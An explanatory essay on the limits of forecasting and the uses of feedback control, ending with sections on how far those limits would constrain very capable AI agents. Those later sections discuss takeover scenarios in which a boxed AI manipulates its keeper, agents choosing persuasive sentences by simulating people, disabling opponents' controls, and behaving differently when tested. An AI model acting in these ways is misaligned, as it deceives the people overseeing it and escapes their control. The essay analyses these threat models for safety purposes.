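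So both players choose heads or tails with certainty. If both were good forecasters, each would know what the other was about to do, and whoever was going to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be forecasting badly. This version of the argument assumes that players care only about the present round. Foster and Young's main contribution is to prove the result for players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and learning method. For almost all preferences, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

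The theorem applies to games like matching pennies, in which any predictable choice can be exploited, and to players who learn only from each other's actions. It also depends on perfect rationality. In the example, A gives up just 0.005 by tossing a coin instead of always showing heads. A player who treated such small differences as ties would randomise more often, and others could learn the probabilities. An outsider may also find the game quite regular. If each player assumes that the other will keep to past frequencies, the long-run shares of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, although neither player learns to predict the next round.

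### Which limits bind only equals?

More intelligence doesn't help a forecaster predict the lamp box, because the box receives the forecast. It also doesn't help a device answer the question Wolpert constructs for it. These limits apply to every forecaster, but they are narrow. A forecaster can often avoid the first by not revealing the forecast and the second by asking a different question.

The other limits depend on how well matched the two sides are. Scriven's agent has to reproduce the forecaster's reasoning, which it can't do if the forecaster is much more capable. Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices allows one to predict the other. Foster and Young show that at least one player fails to learn, but not necessarily both. If A always expects B to play each move as often as in the past, and B works out that rule and A's preferences, B can calculate A's next move and win nearly every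 round.

*Collective motion of predictive swarms* describes a simulation in which agents compete for a resource. It reports that a few agents that look ahead do better than the many that don't, and that they gain by looking further ahead. When most agents look ahead, those that look ahead more get less of the resource, and the group is unlikely to stabilize. Foresight therefore helped partly because the other agents lacked it.

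### Does intelligence make an agent harder to predict?

In an essay on the safety of artificial intelligence, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that no fairly simple method can predict whether a sufficiently intelligent system's actions would be safe. They accept that little follows about particular systems from results based on the halting problem, and offer a different argument. They assume that an intelligent system deliberates by weighing reasons and cannot know the result with certainty until it has weighed them. If a fairly simple method of prediction existed, a sufficiently intelligent system could use it on itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

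The assumption is in effect that deliberation is computationally irreducible, which is plausible if the aim is to predict its exact result. But the argument needs more, because safety is only one feature of that result. A chess program may need an hour to choose a move, yet the move is certain from the start to be legal, because a simple check rejects all others. This certainty doesn't shorten the program's deliberation. Whether safety can be made as easy to check as legality is a hard question, but the argument doesn't show that it can't.

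Greater ability can even make an agent easier to predict. A hundred good calculators asked for 17 × 24 will all answer 408, while the wrong answers of a hundred struggling pupils will be scattered. We can predict the calculators' answers because we know their goal and can find the right answer ourselves. When we can't find the best option, we may still be able to predict roughly what a capable agent will achieve if we know its goal. For example, we can predict that the stronger player will probably win a game if we know that player is trying to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rightly say that an agent's goal can be hard to establish. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may turn out to have red ground as its goal, and start painting the floor when someone gives it red paint.

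How predictable an agent is also depends on whether it gains from surprise. In matching pennies, a cleverer player will be better at hiding any pattern in their choices. Two friends who have lost each other in a strange city want to be predictable. Each tries to go where the other will expect, and the better they are at working this out, the sooner they meet.

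## Steering a system that cannot be forecast far ahead

People often steer things whose course they couldn't forecast. Debnath, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, recorded two volunteers balancing a 57 cm pole. If the finger stays still, a lean of a tenth of a degree grows to about eight degrees within a second, so nobody could forecast the pole's fall much more than a second ahead. Yet the volunteers kept the pole up for 31 and 25 seconds on average, and the researchers class both as novices because skilled balancers last more than four minutes.

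This is feedback control, which means steering a system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. The balancer needs to know only how the pole is leaning now and what it will do in the next fraction of a second. The pole's small wobbles remain unpredictable, and in Debnath and colleagues' mathematical model they are slightly chaotic. We can safely forecast that a skilled balancer's pole will be nearly upright a minute from now, though not which way it will lean.

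### How much a controller has to measure

Suppose an error grows fivefold at every step, outside disturbances add at most 1 mm per step, and we know only that the error is now within 30 mm of zero. A sensor divides that range into six bands, each 10 mm wide, and reports which one contains the error. The controller then corrects as if the error were in the middle of that band. This leaves an error of at most 5 mm, which can grow to 25 mm, and the disturbance can bring it to 26 mm. If the sensor divides the new range into six bands at each step, the range keeps shrinking toward 6 mm on either side of zero. With only five bands, the division would exactly cancel the growth, and the disturbances would widen the range by 1 mm on each side at every step.

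*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that six messages are necessary and sufficient here. In general, the minimum number of messages is the growth factor rounded down, plus one, so an error that grows less than twofold per step needs only two, such as "left" and "right". The result also covers disturbances of unlimited size, provided very large ones are rare enough. The controller then has to check occasionally whether the error has escaped the expected range and, if it has, search wider and wider ranges until it finds the error.

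The data-rate theorem extends this to systems with many variables. In a linear system, errors along certain directions (combinations of the variables) each grow or shrink by a fixed factor a per step. A controller that receives R bits per step can hold the system steady only if

R > Σ log₂|a|

where the sum runs over the unstable directions, those with |a| greater than 1. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, explain it by volume. Each step multiplies the volume of possible states by the product of the growth factors, and R bits can divide that volume into 2ᴿ parts, so the division has to outpace the growth.

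For a single error growing fivefold at each step, the minimum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits a step. Six messages take 2.58 bits, but a controller can get closer to the minimum with less frequent, more precise reports. A second direction in which errors grow by half at each step would add 0.58 bits. Directions in which errors shrink add nothing, so steadying a system with a million variables can take little information if only a few directions are unstable.

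A single long forecast of the same system needs all its precision at the start. In the pinball example, each bounce multiplies errors about fivefold, so predicting 100 bounces would require the first measurement to have about 232 more bits of precision than the prediction. That means measuring to one part in 10⁷⁰, which is far beyond what is physically feasible. A controller also receives at least 232 bits over 100 steps, but each measurement only has to identify one of six bands. Later measurements also reveal disturbances that hadn't happened when the first one was made.

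The theorem gives the minimum needed for stability, and good control usually takes more. With ten bands instead of six, the error in the example would settle within 2 mm. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that if noise in the link between sensor and controller can corrupt any message, very large control errors will still occur from time to time, and their frequency falls only slowly with their size. Nair and colleagues prove that the same formula applies to holding a nonlinear system near a chosen point, using the growth factors at that point, but this result does not cover bringing the system there from far away.

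### Small pushes at the right moment

Chaos makes a system hard to forecast, but it can make the system easy to steer, because a small push has a large effect later. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to use this sensitivity. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating cycles that it never settles into, because they are unstable. The method is to choose a cycle, wait until the system comes close to it, and then nudge the system back whenever it starts to drift away.

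The doubling rule from earlier (double a number, drop the whole-number part) has such a cycle, which alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. If the number is 1/3 + e, the next one will be 2/3 + 2e, and a push of −2e puts it exactly on the cycle. If we can push by at most 0.01, we have to wait until the number is within 0.005 of the cycle, which typically takes about a hundred steps. Halving the largest push doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues also found, in a two-variable system, that the average wait grows as the permitted pushes get smaller, roughly according to a power law.

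They also tested the effect of noise. The system stays on the cycle if every random kick is small enough. If a large kick occasionally throws it off, it wanders chaotically until it comes close again and the control returns it to the cycle. The method doesn't require the system's equations, because one can estimate the cycle and the effect of a push from past measurements. Within months, experimenters had used it to switch a physical system between cycles at will.

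The wait can be much shorter if we also use small pushes to guide the system to the cycle. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) describe a procedure for this and report that it works even with noise. Under the doubling rule, the effect of a 0.01 push grows to more than the whole range in seven steps, so a well-chosen push can send the number almost anywhere within that time. Choosing the push requires an accurate forecast of only those seven steps.

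These methods hold a system to a pattern it could already follow, and they work best when the system has few unstable directions. The atmosphere has a great many unstable directions, and errors in cloud-sized features grow within hours, so steering the weather with small pushes would require measurements and actions on a scale nobody can manage.

Sometimes an unstable system can be stabilised without measuring it. An upside-down pendulum will stay up if its pivot vibrates fast enough. For a light rod 20 cm long with a weight at its end, moving the pivot up and down by 1 cm each way about 32 times a second is enough. This doesn't contradict the data-rate theorem, because the vibration makes the upright position stable. Milton, Ohira and colleagues (2009), in *Balancing with Vibration*, found that people balanced a stick for about twice as long when a platform made their fingertip vibrate by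 a millimetre. This vibration is far too weak to hold up a stick of ordinary length by itself, so it must have helped in some other way.

### When long forecasts lose their value

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It*, ask how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can adjust. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a number X in every period, such as a level of production or the height of a flood defence. The best choice θ keeps changing. In each period she loses

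½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²

The first term is the penalty for being badly adapted, and the second is the penalty for adjusting. Because the second grows with the square of the change, one large change is penalized more than several small ones that add up to it, which gives her a reason to look ahead. Each period she receives new forecasts of θ for all future periods.

Her best policy is a weighted average of her present position and her forecasts. If α is 1 and she discounts the future by 5% per period, her present position and the current θ each get a weight of 39%, the next period's θ gets 14%, and the one after that gets 5%. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, the weights fall more slowly, but a forecast for ten periods ahead still gets less than 0.05%.

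They then suppose that she has a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy to divide among different distances into the future. In the 2018 draft of the paper, she puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment is very costly and the distant future is much more uncertain than the near one. If all forecasts are so weak that they hardly affect one another, long-range accuracy can be worth more. But once short-range forecasts are good, they make up for errors in the long-range ones, because every distant period eventually comes within their range.

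A period is the time between forecast updates, so "ten periods" may mean ten days or ten years. The result also depends on the decision-maker being able to adjust. A farmer can't switch crops halfway through the season, as AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) points out, and so needs a good forecast before planting. Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker doesn't affect what she is forecasting. They consider the model reasonable for a town adapting to climate change, but not for the whole world deciding how much to emit.

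### What defeats feedback

Delay is the best-studied obstacle. A person balancing a pole acts on information that is about 0.23 seconds old. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest stick that someone can balance by responding to its angle and speed after a delay τ:

L = ¾gτ²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A delay of 0.23 seconds gives about 39 cm, and doubling it would make the shortest stick four times as long. Kovacs and colleagues tested this on 27 people who balanced simulated sticks with a computer mouse while the computer added extra delay. The shortest length did grow with the square of the delay. Imprecision makes things worse. In one of their calculations, allowing for a 10% error in how strongly the balancer responds to the angle raises the shortest length from 0.71 m to 1.67 m.

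A controller can partly compensate for delayed feedback by predicting what happens during the delay. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) compare a model of balancing that does this with one that only responds to delayed information, and note that both need an internal model. So feedback shortens the forecast a controller needs but doesn't remove the need for one.

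When corrections are limited in size, errors above a certain threshold cannot be reversed. Suppose an error e grows fivefold per step and the largest possible correction is u. The error shrinks only if 5e − u is less than e, so e must be below u/4. If the largest correction is 1 cm, any error above 2.5 mm will keep growing, however accurately the controller measures it. If each correction also arrives one step late, the error will have grown fivefold by then, and the limit falls to 0.5 mm.

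A controller may also have too few different actions. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby expressed this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. Suppose the weather would leave a room anywhere from 0 to 5 degrees too cold, in whole degrees, and a heater can add either 0 or 3 degrees. The best it can do is to leave the room 0, 1 or 2 degrees too cold. Six disturbances and two responses leave three outcomes. In general, if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then

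number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Holding the room at exactly one temperature would take six settings and a thermometer that distinguishes all six conditions, since extra settings are useless if the controller can't detect when to use them. Better insulation could reduce the number of disturbances that reach the room, so the law doesn't require a separate response to every disturbance.

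A shortage of responses does more harm when the controller faces an opponent. Ordinary weather will sometimes leave the room at the right temperature, but someone who controlled the weather and wanted the room cold could always choose a shortfall of 2 or 5 degrees. Opponents can also falsify the measurements or wait until the controller is slow to respond.

Feedback also fails when the measurements miss something important. Suppose two errors both double at every step and a sensor reports only their sum. If one error is +1 and the other −1, the sensor will read zero forever while both errors grow without limit. More frequent or more precise readings of the sum won't reveal them.

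Finally, feedback works only if people can recover from their mistakes. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is about 63%. A fishery that has caught too much can reduce its quota next year, but no adjustment will bring back an extinct species. When the harm could be irreversible, people have to forecast the danger before acting, or leave a wide enough margin that they don't need to know exactly where it begins.

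### Tumours and interest rates

Doctors usually give cancer drugs at the highest dose the patient can tolerate. This kills the sensitive cells, and any resistant ones can then grow without competition. In adaptive therapy, the doctor instead adjusts the treatment to the tumour's response. Oncologists at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida tried this on advanced prostate cancer, using PSA, a protein in the blood, to measure the tumour's size. They stopped the drug when PSA fell to half its starting level, so that the surviving sensitive cells would hold back the resistant ones, and resumed it when PSA returned to its starting level.

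The tumours stayed under control for longer than is usual with continuous treatment, but the trial was small and didn't assign patients to the two treatments at random. The method doesn't require a forecast of which mutation will appear, or when. Its main weakness, as in the example of the two errors, is that PSA reflects the total number of cancer cells, so the reading can stay stable while the share of resistant cells grows. And if resistant cells grow well even among sensitive ones, holding back treatment only lets the tumour grow.

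Central banks steer inflation in a similar way, by reviewing interest rates every few weeks. The economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule in 1993, with everything in percent:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is how far the economy's production is above its normal level. If the gap is zero and inflation rises from 2% to 4%, the rule raises the interest rate from 4% to 7%. The rate has to rise by more than inflation does, because otherwise borrowing would become cheaper in real terms and push inflation up further.

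Most of the obstacles above apply to central banks. A change in rates can take a year or more to have its full effect, so banks have to forecast at least that far ahead. They can't observe the output gap directly, and they revise their estimates of it for years afterwards. Their main instrument also loses its force once rates are near zero. With one interest rate they can't always reach two goals, since a jump in oil prices can raise inflation and unemployment together. People may also change their behaviour once they expect the bank to follow a rule, a problem known as the Lucas critique. This change in behaviour can help, because firms that trust the bank to bring inflation back to 2% have less reason to raise prices by more than that.

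### Hayek's knowledge problem

A central bank sets one interest rate and leaves millions of other prices to the market. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to set those prices too. Much of it concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Each person knows a little of this, and it changes constantly.

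In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people everywhere use less tin without needing to know the reason. In control theory terms, a market consists of many short feedback loops, in which people respond quickly to a few numbers and to what they can see for themselves. A planner would have to replace these with one loop that has a longer delay and needs far more data in one place.

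Better sensing and computation weaken part of this argument. A planner who wanted a daily figure for each of a million products in each of 10,000 places would need 40 gigabytes a day at 32 bits per figure, which is easy to send and store. Large retailers already track their stock almost continuously and decide centrally what to send to each shop. Prices also don't always carry the right information. The price of coal doesn't reflect the damage from its smoke unless a government adds a tax or a limit.

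But people can only send the planner figures they have, and they often don't know how much they would pay for something, or how cheaply they could make it, until they have to choose. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering such facts, and if he was right, faster reporting can't replace it. People may also misreport what they know. A factory manager who expects the planner to set next year's target from this year's output has a good reason to produce less than the factory can.

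I think the reply succeeds against the claim that there is too much data to collect or process, at least for routine decisions about existing goods. It is much weaker against the claim that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people act. The practice of large retailers supports both conclusions. They plan deliveries centrally, but they still find out whether customers want a new product by putting it on sale.

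## What the limits mean for very capable agents

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much the limits on prediction and planning would hold back a very capable agent, one with far more computation, data and skill than any person or institution. Some think it would do little better than well-equipped people at many important tasks. Others think it would easily outdo them even if it could not predict very far ahead.

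### The case for low ceilings

In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson use games to illustrate that a task can leave little room to outperform people either because it is too easy or because it is too unpredictable. Most people learn as children to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so nobody can play it much better than they do. Pinball leaves little room because neither people nor machines can predict the ball's path beyond a few bounces. Chess is neither so easy nor so unpredictable, and since 1997 programs have played it better than any person.

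AI Impacts uses this to dismiss stories in which an AI locked in a box takes over the world by saying one carefully chosen thing to its keeper and setting off a chain of events. If the chain has 20 links and each works as planned 90% of the time, the whole chain works only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Chaos would make some links far less reliable than 90%.

AI Impacts also doubts that an agent could control people by simulating them. Chaos among neurons typically makes small differences grow in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate simulation of a brain would soon stop matching the original. But manipulation doesn't require exact predictions, and con artists do it without any simulation. An agent could run the simulation many times and choose a sentence that persuades the simulated person in 80 of 100 runs over one that works in 30. AI Impacts accepts that such statistics may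 be predictable, though they could also change chaotically.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where even the best planner has to rely on rules of thumb. According to AI Impacts, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. It argues that finding good rules of thumb is also difficult, and that chief executives may score lower simply because their job also requires charm.

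In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), Wolfram argues that irreducibility will lead to an ecosystem of many AIs with no overall winner, because some possible program will always exceed any achievement we specify. This doesn't follow. A better program may be possible without anyone having built it, so one AI could still outperform all the others that exist. Wolfram accepts that the ecosystem may not appear in the short term.

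In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram extends his argument about irreducible processes to AI. He thinks that AI, like people, generally can't predict the outcome of such a process without working through its steps. Even if he is right, AIs and people may work through those steps at different speeds.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that trained people are already close to the irreducible error in forecasting political events such as elections. They make the easier-to-test prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform these forecasters, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

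Older research on experts seems to support them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that such forecasting is impossible. They argued that no one could have foreseen the twentieth century because so much of it depended on whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao were conceived as boys or girls.

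### Winning without seeing far ahead

People grow crops and have landed on the moon in a world full of chaos, so unpredictability doesn't make planning useless. A very capable agent would gain little only if people had already found nearly all the regularities that exist, which is hard to believe for anyone who expects science to keep making progress.

Sotala adds that the limits on human intelligence have little to do with how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal restricts the size of the head, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. People's mental simulations typically involve about three causes and six steps. It would be a remarkable coincidence if more intelligence stopped helping at just the level where human biology limits it. People are therefore unlikely to be near the ceiling in everything, though they may be near it in a particular task.

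Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that an intelligent agent would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. An expert pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. An agent can also use feedback to correct its plan along the way. If it can detect when one of the 20 links fails and retry that link once, each link works 99% of the time and the whole chain 82%. Sotala similarly expects such an agent to win by adapting faster than its opponents, since no master plan could cover every possibility.

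An agent also needs only to do better than its rivals, who face the same unpredictability. If it has a 55% chance of winning each round of a game that is mostly luck, it has about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001 rounds. In a contest decided by a single round, such as one battle, its chance of winning is only 55%.

Opponents can make steering harder. One commenter noted that people or machines with short feedback loops can cancel an agent's small push, even if they are much less intelligent than the agent. They can also base decisions on random numbers the agent can't see. An agent that wants a lasting effect on such opponents has to keep intervening or disable their controls.

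### What a millionfold improvement would buy

How much an agent gains from better equipment depends on what limits its predictions. The table shows how much a millionfold improvement would help in some simple cases.

| Obstacle | Millionfold improvement | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No known shortcut (rule 30) | Computation | A thousand times as many steps |
| Ten options at every move | Computation | Six more moves examined in full |
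| Errors that grow fivefold per bounce | Precision of measurement | Eight more bounces |
| Too few cases to learn from | Number of cases | Typical sampling error a thousand times smaller |
| A fair coin not yet tossed | Any of these | None |

The gain for rule 30 is only a thousandfold because the work grows with the square of the number of steps. The gain in bounces follows from the horizon formula, and the agent can't repeat it indefinitely because quantum mechanics limits the precision of any measurement.

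A better model can help an agent more than extra computation. If an agent learns that only three of the ten options at each move are worth considering, a millionfold increase in computation lets it look about twelve moves further ahead instead of six. Human experts save effort in the same way. According to the research Sotala reviews, novices laboriously compare options, while experts usually recognise the situation and know at once what to do.

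More cases stop helping once a model has learned the patterns in them. In the Dutch contest to predict births, the best register model hardly improved beyond about 100,000 people. After that, an agent would need new kinds of information. Reading a family's messages, for example, would give it details that no survey covers. This would lower the irreducible error, though it wouldn't reveal future accidents.

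An agent that can act on a system may not need to forecast it. A town with a high enough flood wall doesn't need to know when the next flood will come. An agent that controls a system can also make it more regular, as a railway company does by running trains to a timetable.

An agent can't get sensors, fresh data or ways to act by thinking harder, so people may be able to withhold them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, and focus on preventing AI systems from gaining power. Sotala doubts that lacking contact with the world would slow an agent's learning much, because it could study the many conversations, videos and scientific papers already online, as chess players learn from published games. He thinks physics would probably require new experiments, though.

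### AI forecasters against the best people

Political forecasting tests whether people are near the limit of what can be predicted. After his discouraging results with experts, Tetlock ran tournaments that identified unusually accurate amateurs, known as superforecasters. Sotala reports that their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Much of what ordinary forecasters missed at that distance was therefore predictable.

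AI systems were still clearly behind professional forecasters in 2025. Bots competed with professionals in four quarterly tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the bots' deficits as 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, so they weren't catching up.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off political events. The other half come from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best AI model had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The models were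 improving by about 0.016 a year. In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

The gap seems to have closed sooner. The institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on the market questions.

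The human forecasts date from 2024, which clearly weakens the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment has a stake in this criticism because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

On the market questions, forecasters also see a recent market price, which is a strong hint because it is in effect the crowd's probability. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying that price, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

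| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50.0 |
| Basic AI models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic AI models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Basic models therefore added nothing useful to the crowd's judgement, and the evidence that the best systems add something is still weak.

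AI systems have also beaten live human competitors. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by someone who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, describes recent tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not pass its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

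These results mostly concern the near future. Cassi's best system entered ForecastBench on 10 May 2026, and Dominus used scores from 11 August, so every question that counted towards its score had an answer within about three months. The Metaculus Cup lasts a season. Neither provides much evidence about forecasts several years ahead, where Tetlock's experts did badly.

The usual questions also differ from the conditional ones an agent has to answer when it makes a plan, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed in late 2026 expected the systems to get better at conditional questions gradually, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.

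### Is there room above the best forecasters?

If people were already near the limits of prediction, AI systems would catch up with them and then stop improving. So far, the systems have reached about the human level without an obvious slowdown, so we can't yet tell from their scores whether they will go much further.

The economist and computer scientist Daniel Reeves expects forecasting accuracy to plateau. In 2010, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on cinema takings. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep games even, because nobody would watch a predictable sport. On Metaculus, where most questions are political, professional forecasters' squared error is 0.13 lower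 than if they had always guessed 50%. For the sports prediction markets, the improvement was only 0.04.

Alexander thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best people. To estimate how far, he assumes that its lead will match some earlier advance, such as chess programs' lead over grandmasters. He calculates that, for events that trade at 50% on a prediction market and then happen, the best possible AI would on average have given a probability of between 54% and 62%.

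If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, this would cut the squared error on such questions by 8% to 24%. Most of the error would remain, even on Alexander's fairly optimistic view. He describes the calculation as napkin maths, and the chess comparison is particularly doubtful because chess involves no luck.

Better evidence comes from AI forecasters' mistakes. Telling the Future reports that they can't open some web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident. These errors are all reducible. Telling the Future also reports that an AI system can do a week of a person's research in half an hour, including reading election results in Amharic. Some of its advantage therefore comes from finding information that a person wouldn't have time to look for.

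Disagreement can also show that forecasters haven't reached the ceiling. For a given set of information there is only one best probability, so if two forecasters with the same information say 60% and 80%, at least one is wrong. Whatever the outcome, the average of their forecasts has a lower squared error than the two forecasts have on average. The difference is a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, here 0.2²/4 = 0.01, which is more than half the yearly improvement on ForecastBench. If averaging the best systems stopped helping, we would have some reason to think they were near the ceiling, unless they all shared the same mistakes.

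Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't failed yet, because the evidence shows that AI systems roughly match top forecasters but have no clear lead. It looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, though, since the systems still make correctable mistakes and the best human forecasts may not have been near the limit of predictability.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People may also want to predict what a very capable agent will do. Someone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program, simply by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all the moves without the program's help, but may still be almost certain who will win. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

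1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99.

This forecast works because chess has fixed rules and the ratings summarise many earlier games. An agent facing a new kind of task has no such record. The starting position matters too, since even the best program will lose with only a king against a competent player's full set of pieces. The better player also often loses in a game with a lot of luck.

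A forecast of who will win a chess game also leaves out most of what happens in it. We can know that White will win and still know almost nothing about whether a particular pawn will survive. Likewise, we can know that an agent will probably achieve its goal without knowing what it will damage on the way. Damage in chess is confined to the board, but an agent in the world may be able to take actions that nobody thought to forbid.

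The limits also let us predict some of the agent's failures. For example, it won't know a year ahead whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon.

When no shortcut exists, people can still predict an agent by running a copy of it first. This takes as much computation as the agent uses, which may be feasible. Giving the copy the right inputs is harder. For example, a trading program's next order may depend on prices that nobody knows yet. An agent that can tell a test from the real situation may also behave differently in the test.

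### What looking inside can reveal

Wolfram argues that irreducibility also limits what people can learn by looking inside an AI. If its computation has no shortcut, we would have to trace every step to find out why it did something, and we couldn't expect to find a simple explanation. He also thinks nobody can guarantee that such an AI will never do anything bad. The only systematic way to avoid surprises would be to restrict it to computations that have shortcuts, which would make it much less powerful.

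Wolfram himself doubts that this applies to most neural networks. Data usually pass through them once, in a fixed number of stages, which he considers too shallow for irreducibility. ChatGPT also feeds its own text back in, but in 2023 he thought its computations were still almost all shallow. His assessment is less reassuring for newer systems that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

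Irreducibility also doesn't prevent every useful explanation. If a bank wants to know whether an applicant's address affected a loan decision, it can rerun the decision program with a different address and compare the results. This works even if the only way to find the program's output is to run it. Testing 100 inputs one at a time takes about 100 extra runs, but testing every combination would take far too many, so the bank could miss an effect that appears only when several inputs change together.

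We can guarantee some properties of a computation without following it. Suppose a program recommends a drug dose, and its last step multiplies 10 milligrams by a number that can't be greater than 1. The dose will never exceed 10 milligrams, however complicated the earlier steps are. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system has predictable features, which he calls pockets of reducibility. But he doesn't show that these features include the ones we care about, and his own example is an automaton whose leftmost cell is always black.

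The limit on the dose is easy to prove because it concerns only the program's output. Whether 8 milligrams will harm a patient also depends on the patient's kidneys and other medicines, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the program alone. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards that don't require a full forecast, such as giving an AI system only the access its task requires and making its actions reversible where possible. For example, a purchasing agent limited to $100 a day can't spend more than $3,000 in 30 days, whatever its goal, unless it gets around the limit.
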